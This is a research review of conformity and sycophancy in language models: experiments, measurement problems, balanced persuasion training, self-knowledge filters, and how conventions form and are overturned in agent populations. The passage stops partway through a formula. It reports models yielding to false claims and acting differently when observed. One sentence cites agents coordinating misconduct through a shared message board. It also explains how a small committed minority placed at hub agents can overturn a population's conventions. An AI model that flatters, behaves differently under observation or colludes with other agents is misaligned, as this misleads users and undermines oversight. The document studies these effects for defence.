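A speaker-free control works best for questions of fact, but normative influence requires someone whose expectations the agent can meet. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested for this influence by asking whether a group should display bananas or apples in a room, a question with no correct answer.

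The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit, told it that its peers preferred the other, and asked for its vote. In one version of the prompt, they told it the ballot was secret, and in another, that everyone would see each member's name and vote. Neither statement gives any information about the fruit, so a difference between the two versions suggests the model responds to being observed. They ran each condition 120 times.

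Four of the six models conformed more often when the vote was public. Five conformed more when also told that the vote would count in a performance review, and four did when told that the group would keep working together. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public vote but reacted strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed in these conditions.

This is good evidence that models respond to their social setting, but weaker evidence that they seek approval. A model that reads about a performance review may just be predicting what an employee would do. The 120 runs also provide less evidence than 120 independent runs would, because most of the models ran on settings that make them answer the same prompt almost identically each time.

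### Shared identity and credentials

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether the identity of a model's peers affects how readily it gives way to them. Twelve open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, worked on nine tasks. Each saw seven peers give the same wrong answer to a question that it had answered correctly alone. The researchers told each model which group it and its peers belonged to, based on arbitrary colours, whether they were AI or human, or model family. In another test, they labelled the peers as safety-aligned or not.

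| Peers who give the wrong answer | Conformity |
|---|---|
| No label | 13.3% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% |
| Different group | 7.6% |
| Labelled safety-aligned | 19.6% |
| Labelled not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

The arbitrary colours reduced trust in outsiders the most, lowering conformity to 4.2%. Models did not significantly discount a human majority, which they followed 11.8% of the time. The credential was a single unverified sentence, so a peer could gain influence just by claiming it.

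In a further test, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, the ally's effect depended on its group. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally did not, conformity rose to 21.4%, so a correct answer from an outsider made the models more likely to err. When models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects were no longer significant.

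The majority was wrong in every trial, so the study cannot show whether models would also reject correct answers from another group. If they would, their lower conformity to outsiders is a prejudice, and it helped here only because the majority was always wrong.

### How the measurements mislead

Uncertainty can look like conformity. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied models that face disagreement from a user instead of from peers. They first asked each question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers:

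*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the model chose a given option, and the sum covers all the options. If the model always gives the same answer, *H* is 0. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave way to the user 7.0% of the time when *H* was 0 and 77.2% of the time when it was above 0. For GPT-5.4 on business questions, the figures were 13.9% and 29.9%. Models will therefore tend to conform more on benchmarks with harder questions, although following others when unsure is often sensible.

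*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) identifies a related problem in a test where a student wrongly disputes correct engineering work. The raw score also counts problems the model could not have solved anyway, so weaker models look more sycophantic than they are.

Newer models also give way mainly when the alternative is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to establish how often it used each word. It then chose between its favourite word and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that ten other participants had picked the alternative. If the model already used the alternative fairly often, the alternative's share of the choices rose by 49 percentage points on average. For words the model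 had never used, the rise was 30 points if the meaning was close to the favourite's and zero if it was distant.

A model that rarely changes its answers scores well on a benchmark that counts only harmful revisions. In Qu and colleagues' study, Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4% of its correct answers when all its peers were wrong, the lowest rate of the four models. But it corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when all its peers were right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. This makes Opus look far more robust, but when a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

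Reporting both rates solves this problem and also shows whether outside influence helps overall. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule. If a model's initial accuracy is *a*, its harmful revision rate *k* and its beneficial revision rate *c*, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The change in accuracy is positive only if the starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). In the example with 250 questions, *c* is 0.40 and *k* is 0.35, so the break-even accuracy is 53%. The model started above that, at 80%, and fell to 60%. The result also depends on how often the peers are right, which the researchers decide when they write the script.

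Short replies can hide a model's ability to correct itself. Lee asked models "Are you sure?" while limiting the length of their replies. With 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, even though it gave up slightly more correct answers. Hu and Qu read each model's answer before the model could reason, so the rates they report may be too high for models that think first.

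Multiple-choice questions about facts are also of little use for studying conformity on norms or values, because harmful and beneficial revision are defined only where there is a correct answer. An agent that comes to accept the 9/1 custom because its peers do has conformed, but judging whether that is harmful requires a criterion such as maximin.

Asking a model which split is fair would not be enough to show how it would act. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) points out that questionnaires about values do not show whether models act on those values, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research that found large differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. A better test would be to place the agent in a group that practises the 9/1 custom and observe what it does. Its own demands as a junior agent would reveal little, because it earns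 nothing by refusing the custom. Observing what it teaches newcomers and whether it sanctions a junior agent that demands 5 would be more informative.

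## Training an agent to reject bad influence and accept good influence

The easiest way to stop harmful revisions is to train a model never to change its answer, but that also stops beneficial ones. The training examples therefore have to include both good and bad influence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced an early method that does this, Persuasion-Balanced Training.

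### Persuasion-Balanced Training

The examples come from conversations about trivia questions between two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second tends to agree with the first.
2. The models then take turns. At each turn, the speaker writes several alternative replies, each in a different role. Some roles try to persuade through logic, emotion or claims of expertise, while others give way easily or never give way.
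3. Each alternative starts its own branch, so the conversation grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. A program scores every reply and compares alternative replies to the same message. If two alternatives express different answers, they form a training pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred.

A reply's score depends on what it says and on what follows from it:

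*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y*′)

Here correct(*y*) is 1 if reply *y* gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies directly after *y*. Suppose a model has answered correctly and its partner disputes the answer. The reply "I disagree" gives no answer, so it adds 0 itself, but it scores 2 if two correct replies follow. Adopting the partner's wrong answer ends the branch with a score of 0, so this pair trains the model to resist. If the model had been wrong and its partner right, adopting the partner's answer would score 1 and beat a reply that resisted and led only to more wrong answers.

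Taken literally, the formula favours stubbornness. Agreement ends a branch, so a model that accepts a correction at once scores 1, while one that keeps disagreeing can score more if its partner keeps repeating the right answer. Pairs that favoured resistance were more common, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of them to balance them with pairs that favoured acceptance.

They first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which most of the later methods also use. For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

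*L* = −ln *σ*(*β*[ln(*π*(*w*)/*π*₀(*w*)) − ln(*π*(*l*)/*π*₀(*l*))])

where *w* is the preferred reply and *l* the other one. The model in training gives a reply the probability *π*, and the model before this stage gave it *π*₀. The function *σ*(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and *β* sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other one.

### The cost of one-sided training

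For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained some models only to resist and others only to accept. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the two that produced the conversations. In the first test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the second, the model answered a question and then received the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" In the third, half of the conversations pushed the model from a right answer towards a wrong one, and half did the reverse.

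| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Correct when pushed towards a wrong answer | Correct when pushed towards the right answer | Third test overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2%, 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9%, 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
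| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training did best against misinformation, but it left the model accepting few corrections and did not help it keep right answers in the third test. Some of the resist-only models had learned to refuse to answer, which probably explains both the third-test result and their low accuracy before anyone challenged them.

Balanced training had drawbacks for the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before any challenge fell from 61.6% to 54.7%, and Mistral-7B became somewhat less willing to accept corrections. Both still did much better overall in the third test.

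Stubbornness also hurts a team. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70B model with the weaker 8B model to discuss trivia questions after each had answered alone. Without training, the result depended heavily on who spoke first, because the first speaker is also the first to respond to the other's answer. When the 70B model went first, the weaker model often talked it out of correct answers. The difference between the two orders equaled 82% of the gap between the models' solo accuracies. With a balanced 70B model, the team lost only 18% of that gap when the 70B model went first, and average team accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. A resist-only 70B model consistently made its partner perform worse.

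Balanced training similarly made the order matter much less on commonsense questions, which were not part of the training. Untrained teams averaged 78.5% in the better order and 73.2% in the worse one. Teams with a balanced model also averaged 78.5% in the better order, but 77.7% in the worse one.

To find out how a balanced model decides, the researchers used six features to predict whether the 8B version would change its answer, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was right. The predictions were 96.4% accurate, but only two features had a significant effect: the probabilities that the model gave to its old answer and to the proposed one. With these two alone, the predictions were still 95.9% accurate. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it rated as more probable, so it can still accept a false answer that it rates as probable.

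### Later training methods

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on exam questions and on safety questions, which ask for the safe response to a risky request or situation. After giving its first answer, Llama-3.1-8B faced three rounds of persuasion, towards a wrong answer if its first was right and towards the right answer if its first was wrong.

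| Version of the model | Misled, exam questions | Corrected, exam questions | Misled, safety questions | Corrected, safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Told to be cautious and critical | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked very well on the safety questions but left the model easy to mislead on the exam questions. This is probably because safe answers have something in common that a model can learn, while exam questions require separate facts. The model's accuracy before any persuasion supports this explanation. After training, it rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions but stayed at about 37% on exam questions, so the model became more selective where it had also become better at recognising right answers.

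A model can also distinguish pressure from evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user merely insisted they were wrong, to correct wrong answers when given a relevant reference note, or to do both. Training Llama-3.1-8B only against pressure reduced how often it yielded on a fact-checking test by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced how often it corrected itself when given evidence by 53.7 points. Training for both worked better, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test, the two abilities did not improve together. Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training, yielded more often on three of the four tests after being trained for both.

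It may be hard to train an agent to reject bad influence without making it less open to good influence, because accepting either partly depends on the same components. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that in two small models, researchers found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving way to a user's false claims. Setting these weights to zero made the models defer less to users and left their general abilities nearly intact. But it also made them less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even though the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

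Other projects change the examples or the reward:

- *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) pairs each question with a user who suggests the right answer and one who suggests a wrong answer, so that a model cannot succeed by always disagreeing.
- *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) gives separate rewards for holding a position under pressure and for following the evidence.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has a model answer the same question several times, then trains it to judge between its own conflicting answers.
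- *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) does without an answer key. It scores a model's answers against its other answers to the same question, which reduced sycophancy about as well as rewarding correct answers. But the paper warns that if the model's beliefs were wrong, this reward would preserve the error.

Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models that could see peers' answers, rewarding correct final answers. Their best version averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, so the peers' influence still lowered its score by about five points. Supervised training on model answers did worse. It helped models correct more of their mistakes, but the share of correct answers they kept fell by 16 points.

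### Knowing whether the first answer was right

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that a filter on a model's revisions has a limit that no clever design can remove:

1. If the first answer was right, changing it is harmful, because any different answer is wrong. If the first answer was wrong, changing it cannot be harmful in this sense.
2. A filter that blocks harmful revisions therefore has to pick out the ones that started from a right answer.
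3. This is the same task as judging whether the first answer was right.
4. If the filter relies on signals from the model itself, such as its stated confidence or internal activity, it can do no better than those signals allow.

Hu calls the ability to judge one's own answers "self-knowledge" and measures it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

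Across six families of open models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A combination of three signals averaged 0.72, lower than the 0.78 average for the best single signal. Checking how consistently a model gave the same answer scored at most 0.71. A program that read the model's explanation for its revision scored 0.46, no better than chance.

In one model family, models with 72 billion parameters were only slightly better at estimating their own accuracy than models with 7 billion. Hu did not test the largest current models, which may be better at it.

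The peers in these tests gave no arguments. Before revising, each model saw only how many peers had chosen an option and sometimes how confident they were. A message with real evidence can help a model judge its first answer, so a model could do better than it did in these tests if its peers gave good arguments.

Hu also tried to improve the model's judgement through steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Hu used the pattern that best separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones. At moderate strengths, steering changed harmful and beneficial revisions by nearly the same amount. The difference was less than 5 percentage points in the two models with enough data for a firm test.

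The strongest setting did reduce Qwen2.5-3B's harmful revision rate more than its beneficial rate, by 63 points compared with 30. Hu does not count this as a usable filter because it also removed so many beneficial revisions. The setting could still have raised accuracy if at least a third of the first answers were right. But it had no comparable effect on Llama-3.1-8B, so a designer could not rely on it.

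Lee found a similar limit with a different method, which steered a model towards keeping its answer only when a detector judged it right. The detector scored 0.81, but the method raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in one model and 1.0 in another. A perfect detector would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points, respectively.

Hu's argument is sound about harmful revisions but less exact about beneficial ones, because Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong. In one experiment by Hao and colleagues, 30% of the answers that agents adopted after reading their peers' reasoning replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 34% replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and 36% replaced one wrong answer with another. An agent that always knew whether its own answer was right would never give up a right answer, but it could still replace one wrong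 answer with another.

An agent also shouldn't try to avoid every harmful revision. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that a revision is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose an agent that is right 75% of the time on yes/no questions meets two equally reliable peers who both disagree with it. If all three make their mistakes independently, the peers are right in 75% of such cases. So the agent should switch every time, even though one switch in four will be harmful.

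### What an imperfect filter is worth

Whether a filter helps depends on how many revisions are harmful, how many are beneficial, and how well the filter separates them. Suppose a model makes 100 revisions, of which 60 correct a wrong answer and 40 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Accepting them all produces a net gain of 20 right answers.

A strict filter that blocks 95% of the harmful revisions also blocks 80% of the beneficial ones. It lets through 2 harmful and 12 beneficial revisions, for a net gain of 10, which is less than the model would gain with no filter. Similarly, Hu found that a filter set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

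A less strict setting of the filter can do better. In a later calculation, Hu assumes that the signal has a bell-shaped distribution for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones. Under that assumption, the strict filter corresponds to a self-knowledge score of about 0.72. The other rows show what filters with various scores could achieve if the share of harmful revisions they blocked equaled the share of beneficial revisions they let through.

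| Filter | Harmful revisions blocked | Beneficial revisions blocked | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | +20 |
| Score 0.72, strict | 95% | 80% | +10 |
| Score 0.64 | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Score 0.72 | 66% | 34% | +26 |
| Score 0.89 | 81% | 19% | +41 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | +60 |

In this case, a filter adds nothing at the low end of the measured range and doubles the gain at the top. Hu is therefore right that such filters are imperfect, but they can still be worth having if the model has good self-knowledge and the designer does not set them too strictly.

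The balance between harmful and beneficial revisions matters just as much. If 60 revisions were harmful and 40 beneficial, accepting them all would lose a net 20 right answers, while the strict filter would gain a net 5. That is hardly better than ignoring the peers, which would leave the number of right answers unchanged.

### Groups that start mostly wrong

When agents revise their answers in response to one another, a shared mistake can spread. Hu had agents in groups of 6 to 24 answer questions alone, then revise their answers over three rounds. On questions based on common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right answer in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run. Groups that started mostly wrong did so in 0% to 32%. On science questions, the ranges were 94% to 100% and 0% to 36%, respectively.

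Larger groups did no better. Groups of different models did worse than their best member in all three runs on each set of questions, probably because the models shared many misconceptions. Correct minorities usually lost, although there were only 5 to 21 cases per run. Hiding the peers' confidence made no difference, so the agents seem to have followed the majority rather than the most confident speakers.

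A simple model estimates where the tipping point lies. Let *p* be the share of agents who start with the right answer, *μ* the share of wrong agents who choose the same wrong answer, and *r* the confidence of wrong agents relative to right ones. The right answer has weight *p*, and the most popular wrong answer has weight *μr*(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = *μr* / (1 + *μr*)

Hu measured average values of 0.61 for *μ* and 0.95 for *r*, which put the tipping point at about 37%. At that point, in a group of 100, 37 agents would have the right answer and about 38 would share one wrong answer. If only 30% of the wrong agents shared an answer, the tipping point would fall to 22%.

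Hu then added a hypothetical filter to the model and looked at groups in which at least four out of five agents started wrong. Without a filter, all of these groups settled on the wrong answer. With a self-knowledge score of 0.64, 98% still did, and with 0.89, 41% did. The share fell to 5% or less only at a score of about 0.96, higher than any Hu measured. The model assumes a very large group whose members adopt the majority answer around them, and Hu treats it as illustrative, so 0.96 is a rough estimate rather than a target for designers. Still, a drop from 98% to 41% would be a large improvement, which again shows that an imperfect filter can help.

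### Adding information before the revision

Hu recommends giving a model better information before it revises its answer, because its own signals are limited. The best-tested way to do this is to make its peers less alike. Models made about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when all the peers gave the same wrong answer as when the peers gave mixed answers.

But Qu and colleagues found that models also corrected more of their own mistakes when all their peers agreed on the right answer, so mixing the answers to break up every majority would prevent some of these corrections. The peers need to make their mistakes independently, for example by using different evidence. Records of which peers have been reliable can also help.

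Another remedy is to check the answer outside the group, with a search, a calculation or a program that tests it. Hu recommends this but did not test it. GPT-4's block-stacking plans improved greatly once a program checked them, so the remedy can work where a reliable check exists, but many questions have none.

A model can also produce new evidence by working through the question itself. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* found that, on subjects where models could derive the answer, this helped them keep 7.2 percentage points more of their correct answers and accept 9.6 points more of the corrections. When models were only asked to reflect on their answers, they kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer of the corrections. Working through the question brought a similar trade-off on harder science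 questions and factual recall.

Lee's measurements suggest why reasoning helps. When models had to reply briefly, the internal activity that predicted whether they would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether they would abandon a right one. This link disappeared when they had room to finish reasoning.

Some systems control what agents read. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), a program learns which messages to pass between agents. It earns a reward when a message corrects a wrong answer and an equal penalty when a message makes a right answer wrong. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), a system learns which peers each agent should listen to. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), agents give one another individual advice, so each agent learns which step of its reasoning may be wrong, not only that others disagree. This advice adds information. A program that only selects messages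 still has to estimate which agent is right, but it can compare several agents, whereas a single model can consult only itself.

Finally, an agent can state in advance what would justify changing its answer. If it later changes its answer without meeting that condition, the designers know which revision to examine. Hu tried this with one small model and found that about 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the model's stated condition. This is weak evidence, because the same model judged whether it had broken the condition, and Hu gives no matching figure for beneficial revisions. Stating a condition hardly changed how often the model revised its answer (29.1% of the time, compared with 31.4% without it), but the rate rose to 40.2% when the wording of the request hinted at a change. For now, the method is better suited to auditing revisions than to preventing them.

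### Judging by outcomes instead of correctness

The training methods above mostly need known correct answers, and questions about which customs to adopt have none. A criterion such as maximin could be used instead, with a change counting as harmful if it leaves the worst-off member worse off. With such a criterion, an agent might avoid Hu's limit, because it could try a new behaviour and observe the result instead of relying on its own confidence. This is an inference from Hu's argument and the work on outcome-based criteria, not an experimental finding.

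An agent could judge a new behaviour by trying it and the old one equally often and comparing the average results. Suppose each new behaviour either raises or lowers a group's score by 1 point on average, while chance makes individual results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one trial of each behaviour, the agent would reach only 0.58 on Hu's scale. After 38 trials of each, it would reach 0.89, the best that Hu measured for self-knowledge, and after 77 it would reach 0.96. More trials would bring it as close to 1 as the designer wanted.

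The calculation assumes that the agent can see all the effects and that its trials represent what would happen if others changed too. The second assumption fails in the windfall game, because a junior agent that departs from the 9/1 custom alone lowers the smallest payoff every time. More trials would only make the agent more certain that the custom was better. If the harm falls on outsiders whom the agent never observes, it cannot learn about that harm from any number of trials. If the harm is severe, 77 trials may be far too many to run.

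The advantage comes from observing results, whatever criterion is used to judge them. An agent that answers a programming question can run the code to see whether it works. But if an agent must judge a custom before trying it, it has to predict the results, and its filter can be no better than those predictions.

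## Testing what spreads in a population of agents

Testing agents one at a time does not show how a group of them will behave, because each agent's choice becomes part of what the others see. Designers also have to test whole populations to find out whether harmful behaviour can take over and whether useful conventions still form. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents coordinated misconduct through a shared message board in July 2026.

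### The naming game

Most research on how conventions form uses the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, describe the classical version. Each agent keeps a list of names, which starts out empty, and every round has four steps:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
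2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that name, the round succeeds, and both agents delete every other name from their lists.
4. If the hearer does not have the name, the round fails, and the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose a hearer that knows only "zog" meets a speaker that says "blip". The hearer now knows both names. If the next speaker it meets also says "blip", the hearer deletes "zog". A name that many agents know succeeds more often, and each success removes competing names. A small chance lead therefore tends to grow until all the agents use the same name. They don't need a leader or any knowledge of the group's size to reach this agreement.

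Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar game with language models. Agents from a group of 24 played in pairs, each picking one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five rounds. The prompt did not mention a wider group, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement beyond the current pair, but whole groups still came to use a single letter. Three of the four models reached agreement within about 15 rounds of play for the whole population, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

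The agents' behaviour from round to round explains this. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 repeated its last choice 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, compared two rules that might explain such choices in a game with Gemini 2.0 Flash. One rule predicts the next partner's pick from recent partners' picks, and the other repeats whatever has earned the most points. The first rule fitted the choices better.

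### Preferences that appear only in groups

In the two-letter version, the agents chose between Q and M. The table shows how often each model chose M before it had any memory of the game, and how many of 40 groups ended up using M.

| Model | Chose M with no memory | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
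| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference when tested alone, yet nearly all the Llama groups chose the same letter. The result for Claude could be due to chance.

The preference comes from how a model reacts to its history. After two failures, Llama 3.1 chose M next 55% of the time if it had tried Q and then M, and 85% of the time if it had tried M and then Q. These figures would add up to 100% if it treated the two letters alike. By an agent's third interaction, such differences had raised the overall chance of choosing M to about 56%, and from then on agents met M more often and had more success with it.

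In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined larger groups and more sensitive choices. They used 11 pairs of words that tend to reveal social bias, such as "her" and "his". To avoid querying a model at every step, they recorded how likely it was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions. They then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities.

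Groups sometimes amplified a model's initial preference and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had nearly identical initial tendencies for "her" and "his", but for two of the models, groups settled on "her", and for the other two, they settled on "his".

Larger groups were also more predictable. As GPT-4o groups grew, the share that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so even a slight tendency prevails. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A designer who sees mixed results with 20 agents therefore cannot assume that 10,000 will behave the same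 way.

These games show that testing a single agent can miss a bias that appears as soon as agents interact. The agents were only matching words, so the results are not evidence that a group would treat people unfairly.

### Overturning an established convention

Once a group has agreed on a convention, it may be overturned by a committed minority, whose members always promote the same alternative. The smallest minority that can do this is called the critical mass.

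Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured the critical mass of people needed to change a group's established convention. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 participants had a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm. Anyone in a group could interact with anyone else. Once a group had agreed, the researchers introduced confederates who tried to change the norm. The critical mass was about 25% of the group, while estimates from theoretical models ranged from 10% to 40%.

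Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with language models. They started each group in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Group size | Critical mass to overturn M | Critical mass to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

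The critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, which is a majority, excluding the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q without outside pressure. It depended on both the model and the convention being challenged. Three of the four models gave up Q, the letter that groups were initially less likely to choose, more easily than M. Llama 3 is not strictly comparable with the others because its groups were larger, its agents remembered only three rounds and the researchers ran each test only three times.

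For the other models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds of play for the whole population. Such time limits can affect the critical mass that a test finds. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that adopted whichever of two behaviours had recently been more common among their neighbours. Committed agents moved by swapping places with ordinary ones. In many set-ups, the committed agents always won eventually, so their number mainly affected how long it took. Language models may behave differently, but a designer whose agents will run for months should not rely on a critical mass measured in a short test.

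### Who interacts with whom

In most real systems, each agent interacts with only some of the others, and a few agents interact with many. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents on networks to test how these patterns of contact matter. They used the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded for four models and 11 word pairs.

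Each run started with 10,000 agents in agreement on one word, some of whom were then committed to the other word. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The committed agents were either the hubs (the agents with the most links), the agents with the fewest links, or a random selection. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

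| Position of committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Poorly connected agents | 35% | 15% |

Hubs matter because they take part in more interactions. On the uneven network, the average agent has 8.6 links, and the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each. If every interaction uses a randomly chosen link, those few agents fill

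2.5% × 55 / 8.6 ≈ 16%

of all the places in interactions. The least connected 35% have about four links each, so they also fill about 16%. Committed agents at random positions fill the same share of places as their share of the population, which is again 16%.

This calculation suggests that the critical mass depends mainly on the share of interactions that committed agents take part in, not their number. A designer could therefore protect a system by vetting the busiest agents most carefully and limiting how much of the traffic any one owner's agents can handle. The estimate is rough because it relies on medians, and results varied widely between models and words. The mean critical mass at hubs was 9%, three times the median. In 27 of the tested cases, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed, while some Llama conventions collapsed with none.

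A test in which every agent can interact with every other will often overstate how robust a population is. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for overturning the word that groups preferred was 29% in such a test, but 13% when each agent had only four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%, so a designer has to test the model on the network where it will be used.

Networks also affect whether useful conventions form. With four neighbours per agent, groups based on the model QwQ-32B took up to 12 times as long to agree as groups without a network. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long. The network occasionally changed which convention won, too. In groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" always won when everyone could interact, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four neighbours.

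Fixed neighbours can make agreement possible. Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could interact, but always did when each agent kept the same four neighbours throughout. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, the agents again failed to agree.

Agents can also usually agree with their neighbours while the group as a whole stays divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the naming game, with letters as the names, on eight networks of 16 agents. Each agent had three neighbours, and the researchers varied how many past interactions the agents remembered. In the more clustered or centralised networks, agents that remembered ten interactions matched their partners 89% of the time by the end. Yet more letters remained in use in these networks than in the others, because different clusters had settled on different letters. Agents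 that connected separate parts of a network matched their partners least often.

A test of whether a convention has spread should count how many rival conventions remain, as well as how often pairs succeed. Pairs can succeed often even when the population is divided. If two towns drive on opposite sides of the road, traffic flows smoothly within each town, and the collisions happen on the road between them. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's game, fewer rival conventions remained in both kinds of network when agents had shorter memories, probably because agents with long memories held on to outdated or conflicting experiences.

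### When conformity outweighs preference

In the naming game, agents earn points for matching each other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) removed this incentive. Its agents chose between two opposing positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". One agent at a time saw a list of every other agent's position and stated which position it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier rounds.

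Let *m* be the majority's lean, which is 1 if everyone supports position A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A closely follows

½[1 + tanh *β*(*m* + *h*)]

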